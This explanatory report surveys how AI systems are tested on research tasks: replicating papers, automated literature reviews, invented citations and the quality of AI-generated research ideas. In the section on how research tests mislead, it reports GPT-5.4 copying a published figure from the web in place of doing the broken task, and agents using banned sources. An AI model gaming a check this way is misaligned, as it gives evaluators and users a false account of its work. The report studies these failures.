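
### Rebuilding a study from the paper alone

Rerunning someone's code requires little scientific judgement, because the authors have already turned their idea into a program. Writing the program yourself from the paper is much harder. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets agents this task for 20 machine-learning papers and bars the agents from the authors' code. The researchers worked with one of each paper's authors to write a rubric, a weighted list of what a correct replication must contain. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 items in total.

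The best agent scored 21.0 per cent on average. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning averaged 41.4 per cent after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6 per cent. A low score on this kind of test therefore doesn't show that a model is far behind people, since the experts also scored below 50 per cent.

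*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to the natural sciences and engineering. Its 93 tasks cover areas such as antennas, optical devices, chemistry, materials and robotics, and the agent must use the simulation software of the field. In October 2026 the best system, running GPT-6 Astra, earned 59 per cent of the available marks on average. It fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 results, where full reproduction means a score above 90 per cent. No system fully reproduced any of another 71 results.

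The agents usually built a plausible model and got the simulation to run. They did worst at validation, which means processing the output correctly and showing that it supports the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra earned 73 per cent of the marks for modelling, 69 per cent for execution and 53 per cent for validation. A simulation can run without errors and still model the wrong antenna. Whether a replication that is 59 per cent right saves time depends on how quickly an expert can find the parts that are wrong, which the score does not measure.

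Results also varied by field, from an average of 84 per cent in computational materials science to 34 per cent for radio-frequency filters. These results will soon be out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a measured limit is evidence about one model on one date. CORE-Bench is a good example of this.

### Science questions for specialists

Some tests keep the exam format but use questions that only a specialist should be able to answer. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists got 65 per cent right. GPT-4, which had passed the bar exam, got 39 per cent, and skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent, even with web access and half an hour or more per question. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that o1 had scored higher than specialists on a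 subset of the questions.

Looking things up helps little on GPQA, so it avoids one weakness of the bar exam. But it is still a multiple-choice test, and a high score doesn't show that a model can decide what to investigate.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day deciding what to try next, and Anthropic has tried to test that skill in its Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a study of sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

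Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so, as the company points out, these results don't show that Claude has overtaken researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won about 20 per cent of the time.

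The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure because the models were tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to predict their results, while it already had the information that the researcher's choice had gone badly. A Claude judge may also favour another Claude model's writing style, although the result on the 127 strong moves suggests that it did not always prefer Claude.

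### What the later models have that GPT-4 lacked

GPT-4 normally began its answer at once. From 2024, developers trained models to reason at length before answering, by rewarding them for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first of these models. They can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again before they answer.

Long reasoning is not enough for research tasks. On the public *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, never got above 9 per cent, while GPT-4.1, without that training, reached 33 per cent. An agent that has to install software and repair broken code also needs to use tools well. GPT-4 could use tools if someone built the connections, as in Coscientist, and they improved its results. Without web search, it gave a wrong synthesis for ibuprofen. Developers now train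 models to use tools and build scaffolds for them. How well a model fits its scaffold can matter as much as the model itself. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed 51 per cent of tasks in one scaffold and 95 per cent in another, at the same reasoning setting.

The third difference is how long a model can keep working. At its release, the standard version of GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, fewer than many research papers contain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Anthropic puts this time at about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. For Claude Mythos Preview it was at least 16 hours. On the PaperBenchX tasks, GPT-6 Astra worked for about six hours on average and took about 350 turns.

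These differences limit what we can infer about GPT-4 from the 2026 results. A GPT-4-level model could do parts of many research tasks but usually needed a person to join the parts, whereas the later models can do much of that work themselves.

### How a research test can mislead

Realistic tasks are hard to build and mark, so test designers simplify. For CORE-Bench, Siegel and colleagues started with 5,090 sets of code and data on the website CodeOcean and kept 90. They required code that ran in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command, and results that they could reproduce themselves. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that work on CodeOcean is already more likely to be reproducible, whereas in some fields more than half of attempts fail even with the original data and code. A score of 95 per cent on CORE-Bench could therefore overstate how well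 an agent would do on papers picked at random. Nadgir and colleagues addressed part of this problem with 19 tasks drawn largely from physics, engineering and economics, and the best agents scored 100 per cent. But the designers still choose the question, even in *NatureBench* (2026), where agents can use any method to try to match or beat the published result of a paper from the *Nature* family of journals.

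These tests are small because they take so much work to build. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write, and the PaperBenchX tasks needed more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work. The corrected version of CORE-Bench has only 39 tasks, so a single task separates a score of 94.9 per cent from one of 97.4 per cent. Simpler versions may measure something else. Starace and colleagues also offered a form of PaperBench that marks the code without running it, and o1's scores on the two forms were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.48).

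Attempts at research tasks are also hard to mark. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies three kinds of check: whether the work satisfies a rubric, whether the output matches, and whether the code runs. Matching the output is objective but can be too strict, and CORE-Bench rejected some correct answers over tiny rounding differences. A rubric gives credit for partial success, but an expert may need tens of hours to mark one attempt. Starace and colleagues used a language model instead, at about $66 per attempt. It scored 0.83 for agreement with human markers, where 1 is full agreement. In PaperBenchX, GPT-5.6 Sol marked every system's work, including its own. It ranked itself fourth, behind two Anthropic models, so any favouritism was not strong enough to put it first.

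The last problem is that the answer to a replication task is already public, so an agent can copy the number from the paper instead of producing it. PaperBench and PaperBenchX guard against this by rerunning the agent's code from a clean start. Starace and colleagues also disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using banned sources such as the original paper's code. CORE-Bench had weaker protection, and Nadgir and colleagues found shortcuts in 20 of its tasks, such as a results file that already contained the answer. In one run, GPT-5.4 found that the links to its data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the published figure and submitted the number for the wrong experiment.

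The model may also have read about the study during training. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that agents do worse at replicating recent papers, and suggests this is because the training data contain less about them. Recent papers also tend to need more computing power, so this isn't clear evidence of contamination. Wu and colleagues keep 81 of their 93 tasks secret, which protects the marking scheme, but anyone can still read the papers. Lehr and colleagues had better protection because they used attitude data that were still unpublished at the training cut-off.

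## Testing automated literature review

Reading and summarising papers seems to suit a language model better than other research tasks, because both the input and the output are text. A model's work can also be compared with a strict human version, the systematic review, in which researchers fix a question and rules for which studies count, then try to find every study that qualifies. A meta-analysis also combines the results statistically. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that one review often takes more than a thousand hours of work and may last over a year.

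### What to measure at each stage

An automated review has five stages. A program turns the review question into database queries and collects candidate papers (search). A language model compares each title and abstract, and later the full paper, with the review's rules for which papers to include (screening). It then copies the figures the review needs, such as how many patients took part and how many recovered (extraction). The system combines the findings into a conclusion (synthesis) and attaches a source to each statement (citation).

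Two measures matter for search and screening:

recall = relevant studies selected / all relevant studies

precision = relevant studies selected / all studies selected

The measure for extraction is the share of entries that are wrong or missing. A synthesis should reach the conclusion that the evidence supports. A citation can be missing, or it can be false because the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the statement.

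Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a program screens abstracts. If a search returns 5,000 abstracts and 50 are relevant, a program that rejects all 5,000 is 99 per cent accurate but finds nothing. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* explains that recall usually matters more than precision in screening. A reader can discard an irrelevant paper in minutes, but a relevant paper that the program rejects may never come up again.

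*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. The comparison used 32,357 records from five published reviews to test screening and 4,495 data points to test extraction. The table applies the rates from that comparison to the 5,000 abstracts in our example and assumes that the review needs ten figures from each study.

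| | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies found, of 50 | 48 | 41 |
| Relevant studies missed | 2 | 9 |
| Irrelevant abstracts let through, of 4,950 | 104 | 94 |
| Precision | 32% | 30% |
| Wrong figures extracted | 33 of 480 | 83 of 410 |

*Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports that published recall for screening ranges from about 46 to 98 per cent, so Otto-SR's 97 per cent is near the top. At 46 per cent, our review would miss 27 of the 50 studies. Part of the spread comes from the choice of model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on the same five reviews. Two found at least 90 per cent of the relevant studies in every review, while the third found between 77 and 89 per cent.

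How well a model extracts data depends heavily on what it has to find. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), Claude got all 30 bibliographic details right but found only 40 of 261 key findings. Nearly everything it found was correct, so a reader who checked only the completed entries would have thought it had done well.

### PaperQA2 against biologists

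The best-known early test came from FutureHouse, a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt funds. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox et al., 2024) introduced PaperQA2, an agent that searches for papers, ranks passages from them, summarises the most relevant ones and follows citations to further papers. If it finds too little, it can search again before answering.

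The test of automated literature review used 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent papers, with answers that appeared in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science each answered some of the questions. They had about a week and full internet access, and earned $3 to $12 per question depending on how well they did.

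PaperQA2 got 66 per cent of all the questions right, about the same as the experts' 68 per cent. Of the questions they answered, PaperQA2 got 85 per cent right and the experts 74 per cent. PaperQA2 declined to answer 22 per cent of the questions, while the experts, judging by their two scores, declined only about 8 per cent. The experts earned more for right answers, so they may have guessed when unsure. PaperQA2's higher accuracy on the questions it answered may therefore come as much from declining more often as from better reading.

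PaperQA2 was most accurate when GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, ranked and summarised the passages. Models without a search tool did worse than nearly all the systems that had one. So a model from the GPT-4 family could match doctoral-level biologists at looking up a fact, but only inside software built for the purpose.

Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write 240 articles about human genes. Each took about eight minutes and cost $4.48. Experts compared statements from these articles with statements from Wikipedia articles on the same genes, without knowing which was which. In PaperQA2's articles, 13.5 per cent of statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9 per cent in Wikipedia's. Another 3.5 per cent had no citation, compared with 13.6 per cent in Wikipedia's. That is a good result, but it doesn't justify the word "superhuman" in the paper's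 title, because volunteers write Wikipedia and a specialist's review article would have been a harder comparison.

### Redoing published reviews

A published systematic review lists the studies it used, so researchers can have a machine redo the review and compare the lists. Cao and colleagues did this with 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews doctors use to choose treatments. According to the revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, their system, otto-SR, found 114 eligible studies where the original reviews had found 64, although some of the extra studies may have appeared since. It wrongly excluded no studies in at least half of the reviews. Based on otto-SR's output, which two people had checked, the main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

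The first version of the paper reported that otto-SR did this in two days, compared with about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The 12 work-years are an estimate of what such reviews usually take, and otto-SR's output still needed human checking. Otto-SR also runs on models newer than GPT-4. The University of British Columbia's wiki lists GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction.

*MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole process, from search to finished report, and found much worse results. It gave several systems the research question from each of 86 meta-analyses in the *Nature* family of journals, along with a collection of 140,585 paper records. The best search method placed 92 per cent of the right papers among its top 200 candidates, but no system's final reports named more than 51 per cent of them on average. Even when GPT-5.4 received only the right papers,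 its reports named just 48 per cent of them. The systems reproduced the direction of the original conclusion (positive, negative or mixed) only 51 to 62 per cent of the time.

Part of the gap between these results and otto-SR's comes from a difference in the tasks. Otto-SR's score is based on a yes-or-no decision about every record. Most of the systems that Xie and colleagues tested read up to 200 abstracts at once and went straight to writing, and their reports named only 10 to 13 papers on average. This can't be the whole explanation, because a system with a separate screening step named even fewer of the right papers (39 per cent). However, that system had to write its own detailed inclusion rules, while the others received the original reviewers' rules.

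An automated review can find most of the original studies and still reach a different conclusion. Taherinezhad and colleagues had their system redo a meta-analysis of whether language models are more persuasive than people. It found five of the seven original studies and added three others, one of which was irrelevant. It then estimated the models' advantage at 0.143 standard deviations, compared with 0.020 in the original. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the two results broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.20. But a result within 0.20 of the original could be anything from a small advantage for people to a small advantage for models. A reader of the automated version would conclude that models are somewhat more persuasive, whereas the original found almost no difference.

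Human reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. Hamilton and colleagues (2025) repeated the steps of published reviews and often got different results, though the differences seldom changed the combined estimates meaningfully. Newer models may also be approaching human accuracy in data extraction. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself, used Claude Fable 5.1 to check figures that GPT models had extracted from 30 papers. Claude found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the check was small and done by another model.

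### Invented references and overstated findings

GPT-4 invented few references in the librarian test by Lehr and colleagues, which asked only for influential papers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a harder test, in which Algaba and colleagues hid the citations in 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest references for the gaps. Only 64 to 68 per cent of the suggestions existed. One possible reason is that influential papers probably appear many times in the training data, while the right paper for a particular sentence may hardly appear.

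Invented references now reach print in large numbers. A *Lancet* audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. A separate audit of 111 million references, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. In AI research, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. At a conference on computing education, invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

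Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, began it after a chatbot inserted an invented reference into a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor caught it. In an interview with Lin Zichen (2026), published in Chinese as *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, he said that the audit did not establish what caused the rise in invented references. The timing suggests language models, but weak journal checks and companies that sell fake papers may also have contributed. Review articles had about 57 per cent more invented references per paper than other articles, which is worrying because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews.

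A program that checks references can easily overcount invented ones, because it may fail to find a real paper or misread its title. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) first reported that 17 per cent of references in a set of AI survey papers were invented, but lowered the figure to about 0.14 per cent after a check of the source files.

An overstated summary of a real paper is harder to catch than an invented reference, because the checker has to read the paper. For example, a trial might find that a drug helped 200 middle-aged patients for six months, and the summary might say that the drug helps patients. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals did, even when told to be accurate. When compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries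 had nearly five times the odds of containing an overly broad claim. Such errors can do more damage than an invented reference, because a researcher may plan an experiment around a result that the study never showed.

### How long the checking takes

At a minute each, one person would need 83 hours to read the 5,000 abstracts in our example. Otto-SR would leave about 152 for that person to read, which would take two and a half hours. But it would miss two relevant studies, and the only sure way to find them would be to read all 4,848 abstracts it rejected.

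Reading a random sample of the rejects takes less work, but it is likely to catch only serious failures. If the reviewers read 500 of them, they have about a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two missed studies. If the program had missed 27 studies, the chance of finding at least one would be about 95 per cent.

In another approach, two models screen every record and people settle the disagreements. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) used it to redo a review of bowel cancer treatments. The models agreed on 1,684 of 1,784 trial records, leaving 100 for people to settle. The process found 17 eligible studies that the original review had not included. However, if both models wrongly reject a study, no person looks at it.

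The time saved on data extraction depends heavily on whether the measurement includes a person's work. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 3.5 hours for the model, against 25 to 30 hours for people. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, timed the whole job in a randomised trial. Five experienced reviewers filled in a form about papers on mpox, a viral disease, with or without a summary by OpenAI's o3. They took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without it, a task speed-up of about 1.25. With only 20 attempts, the difference could have been due to chance.

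This trial probably understates what a good tool could do, because the model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, and the reviewers had to judge the paper and propose a clinical action without its help. But researchers also have to judge a paper before they use it, so the time saved on the whole task is more relevant to a research speed-up than the model's running time.

### A climate assessment written with AI

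*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which checking was a large part of the work. Thirteen climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini models to write a report on whether a major system of Atlantic currents could weaken or collapse. The evidence conflicts, and no experiment can settle the question. The assistant drafted an outline and then a full text, and the scientists revised both over five weeks, partly by hand and partly by telling the assistant what to change. They logged a combined 46.5 hours and drew on 79 papers.

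In a survey afterwards, all 13 respondents said the assistant had made the work at least two to three times as fast, and four said more than ten times. Nine trusted it partly, and four did not trust it at all.

The scientists kept the content of 94 per cent of the sentences in the assistant's draft, at least in theme. But 58 per cent of the sentences in the final report had no counterpart in that draft. The most important corrections concerned how certain the science is. The scientists removed the assistant's claim that there was full scientific consensus that the currents were weakening. They also lowered from medium to low the stated confidence that human activity was responsible, and added evidence the draft had missed suggesting that the currents had been fairly stable.

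The twofold speed-up is plausible, and unlike otto-SR's two days, it includes much of the time people spent checking and rewriting. But the evidence is weak. No second group wrote the same report without AI, so the comparison rests on the scientists' guess that the work would normally take 100 to 200 hours. That guess implies a speed-up of two to four times, which doesn't fit the four answers above ten. The log also missed any work done outside the tool. The scientists co-authored the study with staff of Google DeepMind, which built the assistant. Most of the scientists regarded the report as a solid basis that still needed polishing.

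### Whether faster reviews lead to discoveries

Faster reviews speed up discovery only if they change what researchers do. Researchers might avoid repeating others' experiments, notice errors sooner, or connect findings from separate fields.

Of these three outcomes, researchers have come closest to measuring error detection. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to look for claims in 93 biology papers that other papers contradict. It flagged an average of 2.3 per paper, and experts who checked a sample agreed with 70 per cent of the flags. When experts judged claims without seeing its reasoning, they agreed with it only 60 per cent of the time, and with each other 76 per cent of the time. A contradiction is also not always an error, since a later paper may have found out more. Skarlinski and colleagues did not check whether anyone corrected a paper or changed an experiment because of the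 flags. The three Cochrane reviews whose results changed are better evidence, because doctors could act on them, but Cao and colleagues did not measure how much sooner the changes were found.

None of the studies described here counted duplicated experiments. The laboratory in our liver example might learn from a faster review that another laboratory had already switched off the same gene in mice, and save months. Researchers could measure this by giving the tool to some laboratories and not others, then counting how many planned experiments each group dropped or changed because of earlier work. They would have to leave out deliberate replications, which are useful.

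These studies didn't test whether AI tools can find links between fields either. The information scientist Don Swanson found such a link in 1986, when he noticed that papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, described related effects on the blood but did not cite each other. He suggested that fish oil might help patients, and a small trial in 1989 found that it helped some of them. A test of an AI tool could compare the share of its proposed links that experiments later confirm with the share for links that specialists propose without it.

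There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that researchers would put the time they save into more careful work. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model a researcher who spends a fixed time finding out how promising a project is, then either drops it or develops it into a paper. The researcher tries to maximise

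λ = average benefit per project / average time per project

and stops improving a paper once further work on it would bring in benefit more slowly than λ. If AI shortens the first stage, where much of the reading happens, λ rises because each project takes less time. The researcher then drops more projects and stops work on the rest sooner. This happens even though the model assumes that the AI makes no mistakes. If AI instead speeds up optional improvements to a paper, such as follow-up analyses, the model predicts more thorough papers.

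## Testing the research ideas a model generates

After reading the literature, researchers must choose what to work on. In the liver example, that choice shaped the next three years of work. Researchers can test a model's ideas by asking experts to rate the written proposals, or by carrying out the ideas and examining the results.

Rating a proposed idea is far cheaper than carrying it out, but the rater has to guess whether the idea will work. In the two main studies on this question, an expert took about half an hour to review a proposal and earned $25, while carrying out one idea took about 100 hours and cost about $2,700 in pay.

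### Experts rated AI proposals as more novel

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from a model with proposals from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of the 104 researchers recruited, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. All the ideas were about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model.

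The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each topic, the model read related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. A program removed near-duplicates, and Claude ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. Each human idea was matched with an AI idea on the same topic. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that differences in writing would not reveal the source. In a small check, experts guessed the source correctly half the time.

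Reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant (chance alone would rarely produce one so large) whether Si and colleagues counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. AI and human ideas received almost the same overall scores.

The human researchers may not have submitted their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, which makes it roughly typical. Reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

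Novelty is especially hard to rate, because the reviewer may not know the paper that already contains the idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look specifically for overlap between 50 AI-written research documents and existing work. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

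The same team then tested 43 of the ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by AI, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Each of 43 researchers named preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Each had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight experts, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

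| Average score (1 to 10) | Proposal | Finished project | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Novelty, AI ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The ideation–execution gap is the fall in an idea's rating between the proposal and the finished experiment. Effectiveness ratings fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and by 0.05 for human ideas. Novelty, excitement and overall ratings also fell significantly more for AI ideas than for human ideas.

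Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Reviewers of finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious. Six of the 24 called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result.

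Luck may explain part of the swing from AI to human ideas. As proposals, the 24 AI ideas averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in the first study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, slightly below the 5.10 average for all human ideas. Scores that are high or low by luck tend to move back towards the average when the ideas are scored again. If luck fully explains both differences, the real swing was a little over one point instead of 1.83, which is still large.

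### Why the final human lead is uncertain

After execution, human ideas scored higher than AI ideas on every measure. The human lead is significant on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall score, but not on novelty, when each of the 181 reviews is treated as one observation. None of the differences is significant when the reviews are averaged for each of the 43 ideas.

The second method is the right one for a claim about AI ideas in general, because reviews of the same project are not independent. Four or five experts reviewed each project, and if an idea failed badly, most of them probably gave it a low score. Counting each review separately treats that one failure as four or five pieces of evidence. Having several reviews makes each project's score more accurate, but it adds little to what we know about other AI ideas.

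The gap is significant even with only 43 ideas because Si and colleagues compared each idea's second score with its first. This removes much of the variation in quality between ideas, which would otherwise make the averages of two small groups hard to tell apart. The study therefore shows that AI ideas lost the lead they had as proposals, but not that human ideas are better.

It also casts doubt on ratings of proposals in general. In most cases, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a finished project. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting as proposals tended to be less exciting when finished.

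These findings come from short projects in one field, using one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompting project needs little equipment and fits into three months, so it may be a poor guide to research on liver disease. GPT-4 would probably not have produced better ideas, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out more than a year later and was better than GPT-4o at telling accepted papers from rejected ones (71 per cent correct against 61). The models of 2026 are much stronger.

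### How varied AI ideas are

A model's ideas can be good individually but repetitive. In the first study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) examined what kinds of ideas models prefer. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a few earlier works behind it, gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, and asked each model to propose a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, then sorted the human and AI ideas into seven categories by the gap they addressed. Connecting separate lines of work was the motive for 12 per cent of the human ideas and 47 to 64 per cent of the models' ideas.

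To measure the spread across categories, they used normalised entropy:

H = −(1 / log₂ k) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where k is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of ideas in category i. H is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. It was 0.93 for human ideas and between 0.55 and 0.76 for the models. But the instructions told the models to find gaps across the papers supplied, which may have encouraged them to connect those papers.

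Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, got a more favourable result for newer models. They gave 26 models the research puzzles behind recent papers and asked for hypotheses. Models that answer at once gave hypotheses similar to one another, while models that reason at length gave hypotheses as varied as the scientists' own. Unlike the other study, this one compared the content of the hypotheses, which can differ even when they follow the same template. If many scientists rely on models with the same tendencies, fields could narrow to fewer topics.

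### Models seldom reject an idea

Bao and colleagues also surveyed 6,749 scientists, who rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. Models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, a prediction that an expected effect is absent, such as that blocking the protein will not slow scarring. Scientists proposed one in only 0.8 per cent of papers, but in 91 per cent of those cases, none of the models did.

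Scientists scored weak hypotheses harshly, while AI judges gave nearly every hypothesis a score in the upper middle of the scale. No AI judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' scores. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Such a model would give a laboratory little help in deciding which ideas to drop. However, the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and their ratings are also opinions, since nobody ran the experiments.

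*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested stronger models and also ran the experiments they proposed. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, worked as agents and each read seven recent NLP papers. They proposed small experiments in sets of five, set a threshold for success and ranked each set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank. AI judges rated 194 of them sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

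The agents' top choice was the judges' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But it was not clearly better than the experiment the agent had written down first. No people did the task, so the study can't show whether researchers would choose better.

### When experiments are cheap

When a program can test every idea a model generates, researchers don't have to guess which ones will work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code and shows the model the results before it proposes more. In ten rounds, the system cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human method took 2.1 minutes. On a second task, improving a model's mathematics, the system reached 69.4 per cent accuracy, slightly above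 the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. Learning from results worked better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback and keeping the best, but two of the three models soon stopped improving.

Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did better against people in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The agents looked for ways to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small language models. On all seven faults for which the study had human ideas, the agents' best method beat the best idea from 28 experienced researchers, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods and kept the best. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of who has better ideas, but it shows that testing many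 ideas easily can make up for being poor at choosing among them.

Both studies used tasks that had a clear score and were quick to test. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well models design experiments, the strongest entries used no novel ideas, and the gains came mostly from tuning and adapting known methods. A biologist can't try 150 treatments on mice in an afternoon, so the choice of experiment still matters in biology.

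### Are good ideas scarce?

A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few have a very large effect. This is an argument for generating more ideas, since a longer list is more likely to include one of those few. Laboratories have confirmed some hypotheses that AI systems proposed. But two other interviewees argued that AI can easily generate many ideas and that the bottleneck is telling good ones from bad.

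Evidence from drug discovery supports the second view. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that the cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, despite huge advances in science and technology. They argue that how well early tests predict success in patients can matter more than how many candidates a company screens.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 20 would work, but can test only 10. If it chooses at random, it can expect two successes. If a model doubles the list to 200 ideas of the same quality, the laboratory can still expect only two, because it can still test only 10. If instead the hit rate (the share of tested ideas that work) doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, it can expect four.

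A laboratory with some judgement gains a little from a longer list because it can be more selective. The second row of the table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between how good an idea looks and how good it is, with both following a bell-shaped curve. The third row assumes that only two ideas in 100 would work, but that the laboratory recognises every idea that would.

| Expected successes from 10 experiments | 100 ideas | 200 ideas | 100 ideas, doubled hit rate |
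|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in 100 would work, random choice | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 in 100 would work, some judgement | 3.7 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 2 in 100 would work, perfect judgement | 2 | 4 | Not possible |

More ideas therefore help most when good ones are rare and easy to recognise. Parts of mathematics are like this, since a proof checker can confirm a correct proof. Most laboratory science is closer to the first two rows, because running the experiment is the only sure way to recognise a good idea. A model that only adds ideas would speed up that kind of research very little.

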